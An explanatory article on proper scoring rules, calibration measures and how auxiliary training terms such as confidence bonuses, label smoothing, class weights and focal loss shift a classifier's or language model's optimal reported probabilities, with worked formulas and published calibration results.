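# How added training objectives change a model's incentive to report calibrated probabilities

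## What makes a training objective reward honest probabilities

Many machine-learning models output probabilities. An image classifier assigns one to each possible label. A language model assigns one to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it can also state one in its answer, as in "I am 80% sure". Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise or lower the value of a formula, the training objective, over many examples. Under some objectives, a model does best by reporting exactly the probabilities that fit its information. But developers usually add other terms, such as a penalty for overconfidence, a bonus for answers that people like, or a reward for being right, and each can change which probabilities are best to report. The theory for working out these changes is called proper scoring rules. Weather forecasters and statisticians developed most of it between the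 1950s and the 1970s.

A model's belief, p, is the probability that best fits the information it has. Its report, r, is the probability it states. A model that has read too little may have a poor belief, but it can still report that belief faithfully. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability that all the available documents support and the probability that the model's own gathered evidence supports. The reporting gap is the difference between what the model's evidence supports and the probability it reports.

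The optimal report is the one with the best expected score under the whole objective, given the belief. An incentive to exaggerate means only that the optimal report is more extreme than the belief. The network doesn't have to deliberate for this to hold. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study AI agents whose stated confidence determines whether they may act alone, and they explicitly describe their "agent choosing a report" as a modelling convenience. It describes the objective that training maximises, and under suitable conditions an optimiser reaches the shifted optimum whether or not the network has any access to p.

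### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Reported probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 70% of the cases reported at 70% turn out true. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain on each of 100 days, using only three different numbers.

| Report | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
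| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the days: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06. In symbols, it is the expected value of |r − Pr(y = 1 | r)|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. When reports take many values, the analyst first sorts them into bins of similar confidence.

It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so a second forecaster who says 0.4 every morning has an ECE of zero, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning concentration on particular outcomes. Similarly, Lovén and colleagues point out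 that an AI agent can pass a calibration audit by reporting its average success rate on every task, even though its reports give no information about the individual task.

Some authors, including Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, use "calibrated" in a stronger sense, to mean that the report equals the belief, r = p. "Honest" is a better word for that. Honest reports are calibrated when the beliefs are correct, but a model can also give calibrated reports that differ from its beliefs.

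Minimizing ECE can also reward misreporting, even by a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose 100 fair coin flips are followed by some events whose outcomes are certain. The honest report for each flip is 0.5, but chance may bring 52 heads, which leaves a small measured error. The forecaster can erase it by reporting 0.5 instead of 0 on four later events that are sure to fail, since 52 successes in 104 cases is exactly one half. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses a similar strategy to show that misreporting can bring ECE to zero while honest reports leave an error from sampling noise.

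Even a simple strategy can beat honest reporting. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which always predicting 0.5 yields a lower measured ECE than reporting the true probabilities. When outcomes are spread over many distinct predictions, each prediction has few cases, so the observed frequencies differ from the predicted probabilities by chance. A constant prediction avoids this by keeping all the cases together. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that, for the same reason, this type of metric can give the less informative of two predictors a better score just because its probabilities are coarser.

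ECE is not the only calibration measure that can reward misreporting. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examined a wide range of measures and found that, under almost all of them, misreporting can score much better than honesty. Later work constructed measures that honest reports minimise when cases are judged together as a batch. For forecasts that arrive one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no measure can be exactly truthful while also giving right probabilities a low error and wrong ones a high error. ECE is a poor training objective, though it is reasonable to check after training.

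### Scores that honest reports maximise

The problem of gaming was on meteorologists' minds early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to score the stated probability by its squared distance from what happened. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is

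(r − y)²,

and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figure and makes 2 the worst possible result.) Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 in that version, against 0.42 for stating the period's true rain frequency of 0.3 every time. In the 100-day example the single-event version gives the first forecaster 0.20 and the constant one 0.24. So the Brier score prefers the informative forecaster, where ECE preferred the other.

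Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with the results. When the forecast probability was between 0.80 and 1.00, it rained half the time. The forecasts ranked the days roughly correctly by chance of rain but overstated that chance, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a reported probability against what happened. It is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than their actual belief, and strictly proper if they would always expect a worse one. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes a proper rule as one that gives a forecaster no reason to lie about a belief. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952.

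The Brier score passes by a line of algebra. With belief p, the event happens with probability p and costs (1 − r)², and otherwise the cost is r². The expected cost is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second part does not contain r. The first is smallest at r = p and nowhere else.

The log score pays log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not, and here higher is better. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss, on which developers train most classifiers and language models. The expected score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r), and its slope in r is

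p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope is positive below p and negative above it, so the maximum again sits at r = p.

The Brier and log scores differ in how heavily they penalize reporting a probability other than the one you believe. If you believe 0.7, reporting 0.9 raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.04 and the expected log penalty by about 0.15. Reporting 1 raises the Brier penalty by 0.09 but makes the log penalty infinite, because there is a 30% chance of being certain and wrong. Bounded scores like Brier have a practical advantage. Greenberg, who was designing an app for training people's judgement, wanted to limit the points a single prediction could lose so that one bad guess would not make the rest of the game irrelevant. The disadvantage of a bounded score appears when another part of the objective rewards exaggeration.

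The plain absolute difference |r − y| looks just as sensible as the squared one, and it is improper. Its expected value is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r,

a straight line in r, and a straight line has its lowest point at one end. For any belief above one half the best report is 1, for any belief below it the best report is 0, and at exactly one half every report does equally well. Someone who believes 0.6 expects to lose 0.48 by saying so and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Linear scores of this family, among which Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, counts the mean absolute probability error, are therefore hazardous as rewards. Gneiting and Raftery find a similar fault in the linear score for continuous quantities, which pushes forecasters to pile too much probability on the likeliest values.

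The zero-one score falls between the two. It gives 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability happens and 0 otherwise. It is proper because an honest report always gives the most likely outcome the highest probability, but it is not strictly proper because, with a belief of 0.6, reports of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.99 all get the same score.

The difference between these cases follows from a theorem in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (Schervish, 1989), which Gneiting and Raftery restate. The theorem concerns users who act whenever the reported probability exceeds some threshold q, which depends on how harmful acting wrongly is relative to failing to act. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of these users' losses across all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses the weight 1/(q(1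 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. The zero-one score puts all its weight on q = 1/2. A score is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds carries some weight, because then any misreport leads some user to the wrong action.

### Testing an added term

Real objectives contain more than a score. An auxiliary term is anything else in the loss or reward, and there is a mechanical way to find out what it does: write the expected value of the whole objective as a function of r, holding the belief p fixed, and find the r at which it is largest. (Losses enter with a minus sign.)

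Adding a term that does not depend on the report changes the expected score by the same amount for every report, so the best report stays the same. Adding another proper score is also safe, because its expected value is also highest at r = p, and the sum is strictly proper if at least one of the scores is. Dividing is riskier than adding. Forecasters often rescale their average score against a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, though, the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

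If an added term depends on both the report and the outcome, its exact form determines whether honest probabilities remain the best report. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, wants to choose among saved versions of a classifier using a metric that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. The Brier score alone does not do this. In one example with three classes, a correct forecast receives a penalty of 0.653, while a wrong near-tie of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 receives only 0.520. Ahmadian therefore adds a fixed penalty for misclassification. This is equivalent to adding a zero-one score, and the total stays strictly proper as long as ties have a single winner fixed in advance.

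If instead the rule counts every tied class as correct, the penalized score is no longer proper. Suppose the belief is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.1. An honest report incurs the penalty with probability 0.4, so the expected penalty is 0.04. A report of exactly 0.5 is never penalized and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so it scores better overall. The released code for an earlier version of this penalty resolves ties this way.

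That leaves terms that depend on the report alone: a bonus h(r) for sounding confident, say, or a charge for it. For smooth scores these always do damage unless they are constant, and the proof is short. It starts from a result of McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), which Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous: behind every strictly proper score stands a strictly convex curve G, and the expected score of report r under belief p is

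G(r) + G′(r)(p − r).

If a model believes the probability is p but reports r, its expected score is the height at p of the tangent to the curve G at r. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the highest tangent at p is the one that touches the curve there. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting r = p, the honest report. The Brier score has G(r) = −r(1 − r), and the log score has G(r) = r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r).

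Now add h(r) and take the slope of the total. The terms in G′ cancel, leaving

G″(r)(p − r) + h′(r).

Honest reporting is optimal only if this derivative is zero at r = p. The first part is zero there, so h′(p) must be zero too. This holds for every belief p strictly between 0 and 1, so h is constant. Lovén and colleagues state and prove the result in this form and note that it follows from the classical theory. A bonus that jumps at an approval threshold is not smooth, so this argument does not cover it, but it also rewards dishonest reports. A model whose belief is just under the threshold can get the whole bonus by raising its report to the threshold, and it loses very little score by doing so.

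### How far the report moves

The same equation gives the size of the distortion. Write the bonus as λh(r), with λ for its weight relative to the score. Setting the slope to zero gives

r − p = λh′(r) / G″(r),

so the shift is the steepness of the bonus divided by the curvature of the score. For Brier the curvature is 2 everywhere and the shift is λh′(r)/2. For the log score it is 1/(r(1 − r)) and the shift is λh′(r)r(1 − r), which shrinks towards both ends of the scale. The formula holds where the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the bonus has a steep rise somewhere far from the belief, the equation can have several solutions, and with enough weight on the bonus the optimum jumps to the distant one.

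Lovén and Tarkoma credit the set-up to Boutilier, who studied an expert with a stake in the decision that the forecast would trigger. The set-up also covers many other cases, such as label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers that acts as an added term depending only on the report.

The simplest bonus is 0.2r, which increases the reward in proportion to the reported confidence r. Under the Brier score, the optimal report is p + 0.1, where p is the model's belief, so a belief of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.70. Under the log score, the optimal report for the same belief satisfies r − 0.6 = 0.2r(1 − r), which gives an r of about 0.65.

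| Belief | Optimal report, Brier plus 0.2r | Optimal report, log plus 0.2r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the Brier column, the formula gives a report above 1 for any belief above 0.9. Reports can't exceed 1, so the best report is 1 for every belief from 0.9 upwards. This never happens under the log score with a bonus of this kind, because the expected penalty for reporting 1 is infinite for any belief short of certainty. A bounded score such as Brier limits the penalty for false certainty, so a modest bonus can outweigh it.

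### What becomes of the belief

A miscalibrated report can still reveal the model's belief. In the Brier column, the report is 0.1 too high for every belief below 0.9. An ordinary audit would find these reports miscalibrated, but anyone who knows the bonus can subtract 0.1 to recover the beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma give the general formula, p = r − λh′(r)/G″(r), which works for both straight-line and curved bonuses as long as the optimal report is strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who does not know the bonus has to estimate the shift from outcomes, as Brier suggested for the rain forecasts. By a bound in Lovén and colleagues, about 600 observed outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.1 with a 5% chance of error in either direction, and halving the inflation quadruples the number.

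When different beliefs share one optimal report, they are pooled, and no correction can recover them from the report. Under the Brier score with its bonus, beliefs of 0.91 and 0.99 both lead to a report of 1. An analyst can restore calibration by replacing that 1 with the frequency observed among such cases, perhaps 0.95, but the corrected report still doesn't distinguish the two beliefs. This is the constant forecaster's problem on a smaller scale. The absolute score pools far more severely, since the report shows only which side of one half the belief was on.

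An objective can also ignore the reported confidence. If a language model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence r it states, then for a given answer every r has the same expected reward. A report of 0.05 is therefore as optimal as one of 0.95. The objective gives no basis for predicting r, which will depend on earlier training and on side effects of whatever else training changes.

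Finally, a model trained on a strictly proper objective may still be miscalibrated because training stopped short of the optimum. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, name imperfect optimisation and limits on what functions the model can express as causes, and add that most theory assumes unlimited data. They build on the post-processing gap, which measures how much the squared loss would fall if a gently varying correction were added to the model's outputs. If every report is 0.1 too high, subtracting 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01. Earlier work they cite proved that this gap is small exactly when a smoothed relative of ECE is small. So a model trained on a proper loss is close to calibrated once no simple correction to its outputs would improve that loss, even if it is far from the best possible predictor.

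A model that has not reached the optimum of a proper objective can look the same from the outside as one that has reached the optimum of an improper objective. More data, a larger model or longer training tends to bring reports closer to the model's beliefs if the objective is proper, but closer to the distorted optimum if it is improper.

The two problems can also compound. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers losses that weight some errors more heavily than others. The distortion from these weights is invertible in theory, but in practice developers combine the weighted loss with regularisation, which penalises complexity and pulls predictions towards the middle. The combination can affect which distinctions the model learns. In Gans's extreme case, inputs that deserve a low probability and inputs that deserve a high one get nearly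 the same output, and no threshold applied afterwards can separate them.

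## Label smoothing, class weights and focal loss in classifiers

Developers of image classifiers change the training loss for many reasons that have little to do with calibrated probabilities, such as raising accuracy or missing fewer cases of a rare disease. Label smoothing, class weights and focal loss are well-known examples. Under each, the probability that minimizes expected loss differs from the model's belief, though a formula can recover the belief from the report. Plain cross-entropy is strictly proper, so it causes no such shift. Yet networks trained with label smoothing or focal loss often have lower measured calibration error than those trained with plain cross-entropy, because large networks tend to become overconfident during training and these two losses counteract that.

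### Label smoothing

An image dataset usually gives each picture a single "hard" label, which cross-entropy treats as a probability of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes a small share ε of the probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

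If the label is class y, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log r_y − (ε/K) Σ_k log r_k.

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, slightly scaled down. The second part does not contain the label at all. It is a charge on the report alone, and it is lowest when every class gets the same probability. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, write the loss in the same two parts. By the test for an added term, a charge like this must move the optimal report. To see where, average over the labels that might occur. Class k is the label with probability p_k, so the expected loss is

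−Σ_k [(1 − ε)p_k + ε/K] log r_k.

This is the expected cross-entropy for a model whose belief is the quantity in square brackets. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the best report equals that quantity:

r_k = (1 − ε)p_k + ε/K.

With ten classes (K = 10) and ε = 0.1, label smoothing turns a belief of p = 0.95 into an optimal report of r = 0.865. The inverse, p = (r − ε/K)/(1 − ε), recovers the belief from the report. The highest possible optimal report is 0.91, so a network that reports 0.97, for which the inverse gives an impossible belief of 1.07, is not at the optimum.

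### Class weights

When one class is rare, a developer may multiply the loss on its cases by a weight w. For two classes, with p as the belief that the case belongs to the rare class, the expected loss becomes

−wp log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r).

Its slope is zero where wp/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which gives

r = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

A class weight of w multiplies the odds of the model's belief, p/(1 − p), by w. With w = 4, a belief of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) becomes a report of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1). Dividing the reported odds by w recovers the odds of the belief. In probabilities, a report of r corresponds to a belief of p = r/(r + w(1 − r)).

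Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* that class weights distort the optimal report in the same way under any differentiable, strictly proper loss, including the Brier score. If a model assigns probability p to the positive class, and that class has weight w relative to the other, the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). This is because the weighted expected loss is a constant times the ordinary expected loss of a model that assigns probability wp/(wp + 1 − p), and a strictly proper loss is minimized by reporting the assigned probability.

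They also tested whether real networks follow the formula, using 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labeled pneumonia. They trained 121-layer image networks with positive cases weighted 1, 9 or 99 times as heavily as negative ones. For each image, they averaged the predicted probabilities from 80 networks that had not been trained on it. They then sorted the images into ten groups by this average and compared the mean prediction in each group with the actual rate of pneumonia.

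The reports were calibrated only with equal weights. With the other weights they were far too high, as the formula predicts. At w = 99, for example, a belief of 0.01 should become a report of 0.5. The measured curves lay very close to the predicted ones, and applying the inverse formula to the reports made them match the observed pneumonia rates. This is good evidence that a trained network can behave like an optimal reporter under a distorted loss. But Caplin and colleagues think averaging over 80 networks probably explains why the corrected reports were calibrated, since single networks trained with cross-entropy are often overconfident. A developer with one network shouldn't expect as close a fit.

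Changing the mix of training cases has the same effect on the optimal report as weighting the classes. Discarding nine in ten negative cases at random multiplies the odds of a positive by 10, as does giving positive cases a weight of w = 10. The two methods can still produce different networks because they affect training differently.

Someone who wants fewer missed cases can lower the decision threshold instead of weighting the loss. A user who treats a patient whenever an honest report exceeds 0.2 makes the same decisions as one who treats whenever a report trained with w = 4 exceeds 0.5. Gans recommends the honest report in most settings because other users may need other thresholds, but allows an exception where working out the right threshold takes too much effort for the people who decide.

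### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues proposed the focal loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where easy background regions greatly outnumber the objects. If r is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − r)^γ log r,

where the developer chooses γ. Setting γ = 0 gives cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the extra factor is 0.01 when r is 0.9 and 0.81 when r is 0.1, so the examples that the network already classifies confidently count for very little.

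To find the optimal report, write g(r) for the rate at which the loss falls as r rises:

g(r) = (1 − r)^γ / r − γ(1 − r)^(γ−1) log r.

Take two classes and a belief p in the first. Raising the report lowers the expected loss at rate p·g(r), because the first class may be correct, and raises it at rate (1 − p)·g(1 − r), because the second may be. At the optimum the two rates are equal, which gives the inverse map directly:

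p = g(1 − r) / (g(r) + g(1 − r)).

For γ = 2, g(0.70) is about 0.343 and g(0.30) is about 3.319, so a report of 0.70 corresponds to a belief of about 0.91. This distortion is much larger than label smoothing usually causes. The table shows the optimal reports for all three losses with two classes.

| Belief | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Class weight, w = 4 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
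| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.85 |

In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero, and found a map from the reported probabilities back to the model's beliefs for any number of classes. Let p_k be the model's belief in class k, r_k the probability it reports, and g(r_k) the rate at which the focal loss falls as r_k rises. At the optimum, p_k·g(r_k) is the same for every class, since otherwise moving a little probability from one class to another would lower the loss. The belief in class k is therefore proportional to 1/g(r_k). The map needs no extra data and never changes which class has the highest probability. The hinge loss, used to train support vector machines,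 has no such map.

With two classes, the focal loss always pulls the optimal report towards one half. With many classes, it can also push the optimal report for the most likely class above the model's belief. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, γ = 2, and the belief is 0.084 for one class, with the rest spread evenly over the other 999. The optimal report for that class is then about 0.10. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that this overconfidence occurs only when the top report is below one half.

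A test of the theory used an artificial three-class problem with known true probabilities. A small network trained with cross-entropy reported those probabilities closely. Networks trained with the focal loss chose the right class just as often but were underconfident, more so for larger γ. The inverse map reduced this error almost to zero.

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) proves that the focal loss is equivalent to applying a strictly increasing map that raises confidence, then a proper loss to the map's output. Training with the focal loss is thus the same as adding this map to the network as a fixed last layer, training with the proper loss, and removing the layer before use. Without that layer, the network's reports are less confident than the ones the proper loss evaluated.

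### Why large classifiers become overconfident

Large networks trained with cross-entropy are often miscalibrated, even though cross-entropy is strictly proper and so ought to produce calibrated probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to this problem and connected it with overfitting.

Honest reports provably minimise the expected value of a proper loss over all possible cases, but training minimises the average loss over a fixed sample. In that sample, each picture typically appears once, with one hard label. A network large enough to memorise the sample gets the lowest loss by assigning probability 1 to every training label, even where the labels of similar new pictures would vary. This overconfidence comes from the difference between the sample and all possible cases, and no choice of proper loss removes it.

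In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. After the 150th pass through the data, the loss on training images kept falling while the loss on test images rose. The whole rise came from misclassified test images. The network grew steadily more confident in the wrong class for these images, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set rose at the same time.

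A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite gap between logits. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its weights larger, which widens every gap, including the gaps on images it misclassifies.

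Guo and colleagues popularised a simple fix called temperature scaling. After training, the developer divides all logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to give the best results on held-out data. A temperature above 1 reduces confidence and one below 1 increases it, but neither changes the predicted class. According to Komisarenko and Kull, networks trained with cross-entropy often need a temperature between 1.5 and 3.

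### Two errors that offset each other

Label smoothing directly penalises this overconfidence. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the loss on a memorised image is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.91 to the labelled class. This requires that class's logit to exceed each of the others by only log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and increasing the weights to widen the gap further no longer reduces the loss.

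Mukhoti and colleagues point out that if every training label is hard and the network can memorise it, the focal loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest at a report of 1. The shift in the table above appears only where the network must give similar images the same report. On memorised images, the focal loss weakens the pressure to become more confident. Its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times r·g(r), which is about 0.03 at a report of 0.9 with γ = 2. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the last-layer weights of the focal-loss networks started larger than those of the cross-entropy network and ended smaller.

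Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether stopping training earlier would improve calibration. Choosing the cross-entropy network with the lowest validation ECE did improve it, but test error was significantly higher.

By 2020, there were several remedies for poor calibration. Müller and colleagues had reported in 2019 that label smoothing greatly improves calibration, and Mukhoti and colleagues reported that focal loss improves it further. Results in *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) allow a comparison of the two methods on ResNet-50, using the image datasets CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Bahavan and colleagues took some of the numbers from earlier work with the same set-up and ran the label-smoothing networks themselves.

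| ECE on test images, % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.85 | 13.59 | 3.73 |
| Label smoothing | 3.59 | 5.42 | 2.56 |
| Focal loss | 3.90 | 4.81 | 2.96 |
| Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | 3.68 | 2.93 | 1.63 |

Both improper losses beat cross-entropy on all three datasets, but training with cross-entropy and then fitting one parameter works about as well as they do on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on the other two.

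If the benefit comes from two errors that offset each other, a stronger shift should eventually go too far, and Komisarenko and Kull's experiments show that it does. They trained ResNet-50 networks with several values of γ and recorded the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on held-out images. A temperature above 1 means the network was overconfident before the correction, and one below 1 means it was underconfident.

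| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Focal, γ = 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The temperature falls steadily as γ grows and crosses 1 on all three datasets, though at different values of γ. On CIFAR-10, γ = 3 already leaves the network underconfident, while on Tiny-ImageNet it is almost exactly right. Komisarenko and Kull also give a rough calculation. The map implicit in the focal loss resembles temperature scaling with T of about 0.4 to 0.5 for common values of γ, and correcting for overfitting requires T of about 2 to 2.5. The product is close to 1, so the network needs hardly any further correction.

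The best γ for calibration also depends on how much the network can overfit. On CIFAR-10, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 (plain cross-entropy) for an 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. It rose to 3 when they gave the 110-layer network only a tenth of the data. So the more a network can overfit, the larger the shift needed to offset it. In further tests on 30 datasets, the focal loss usually gave worse calibration than cross-entropy, so the results for large networks on popular image benchmarks can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

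This also affects whether the true probability can be recovered. The inverse map assumes that the network reached the optimum of the focal loss. On SVHN, a large dataset of house-number photographs, the map greatly improved calibration. On CIFAR-10 it made calibration worse, because the networks had overfitted and the map removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the resulting overconfidence. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues combined the focal loss with label smoothing, which had already removed much of the overconfidence, larger values of γ only worsened calibration, and the inverse map improved it again.

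A fixed shift is also the same for every image. Bahavan and colleagues split the ECE into a part from overconfident reports and a part from underconfident ones, and found that label smoothing reduces the first but substantially raises the second. Their method varies the amount of smoothing from image to image during training, using the size of the network's internal activations as a sign of confidence. On ResNet-50, it lowered ECE from 5.42% to 4.29% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.59% to 1.29% on CIFAR-10, but with the deeper ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 6.08% to 7.48%.

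The calibration error that remains after a fixed amount of smoothing depends heavily on the task. Bahavan and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, another kind of image network, to identify bird species and aircraft models. With cross-entropy, its ECE was about 26% on both tasks. Label smoothing cut this to 5% for the birds but only to 21% for the aircraft. These are single runs, so the exact figures could change, but a developer can't count on the two errors matching.

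### When temperature scaling follows

Komisarenko and Kull's results are mixed on whether the training loss still matters once a developer fits a temperature. After temperature scaling, the focal loss with γ = 3 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 (1.3% against 3.0%) and Tiny-ImageNet (2.2% against 5.6%), but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (1.5% against 1.0%). The Tiny-ImageNet figure for cross-entropy is more than three times the 1.63% in the earlier table, which comes from the same type of network with a different training set-up, so it is hard to attribute the differences to the loss alone.

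A single temperature is not always the right correction. Komisarenko and Kull show that for focal loss with two classes, the exact inverse map differs by less than 0.001 from temperature scaling with a well-chosen T, but with three or four classes the difference can reach 0.08. They therefore propose fitting the focal map and a temperature together, which lowered ECE for every network they tested. With cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 3.0% to 2.1%.

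Label smoothing is a worse match for temperature scaling, even with two classes, because no single temperature corrects every report. With ε = 0.1, restoring a report of 0.77 to a belief of 0.80 requires a temperature of 0.87, while restoring 0.94 to 0.99 requires about 0.60. The exact inverse formula is better if the network has reached the label-smoothing optimum; otherwise, a correction fitted to held-out outcomes is safer.

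### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidence does little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital needs that separation if it wants to accept the confident diagnoses and send the rest to a doctor. Researchers call this selective classification, and they measure coverage, the share of cases the system accepts, against the error rate among those cases.

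Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing does harm here in practice, although in theory it should not, because the optimal report still rises with the belief and so keeps the same order. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a third on street scenes, where the task is to label every pixel, varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the system accepted nearly everything. As the system became more selective, the networks trained with smoothing did worse than those trained without it, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. With errors limited to 1% on ImageNet, every network trained with smoothing had to reject almost all images. In one street scene, the networks trained with and without smoothing both labelled part of a pavement as road, but the one trained with smoothing did so with extremely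 high confidence.

Xia and colleagues trace the harm to the gradients. For a softmax output, the slope of the cross-entropy in a class's logit is the report minus the target. Label smoothing changes the target for the predicted class from p to (1 − ε)p + ε/K, so it adds a downward push on that logit of

ε(p − 1/K),

where p is now the true probability that the prediction is right. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 when p is 0.95 and 0.03 when p is 0.30. Smoothing therefore lowers the network's confidence most on the predictions that are probably right. If the network fitted every image equally well, it would settle at the new optimum with the order intact. Real networks fit some images badly. When a network is confidently wrong about an image, the push is weak and the confidence stays high compared with that of correct predictions.

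Temperature scaling can't repair this with two classes, since dividing all logits by one number doesn't change the order of the reports. With more classes it can change the order somewhat, but it isn't designed to. Xia and colleagues found that logit normalisation recovered the coverage lost to smoothing. This method rescales each image's logits separately, lowering confidence more where the largest logit is high. So the logits still contained the information about which answers were right, although the top probability no longer reflected it.

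The finding matters because label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that researchers sometimes don't mention using it. Earlier surveys had found that many accurate public models were surprisingly bad at selective classification, and Xia and colleagues note that many of those models were trained with label smoothing.

### Calibration when the data change

All the offsets so far were measured on test images that resemble the training images. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera moves to another region, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does. A shift in confidence that offset the effect of overfitting on familiar data is then too small.

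Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real dataset shifts, from satellite and wildlife photographs to mammograms. They compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, the focal loss and entropy regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the report's entropy (a measure of how spread out the reported probabilities are) from the loss. This added term also depends only on the report. With two classes and their weight of 0.1, it turns a belief of 0.92 into a report of 0.90.

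Without recalibration after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under distribution shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, the ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method did as well alone. But the combination often worsened calibration on familiar data, as one would expect, because a reduction in confidence that suits data from a new scanner is too large for data from the old one.

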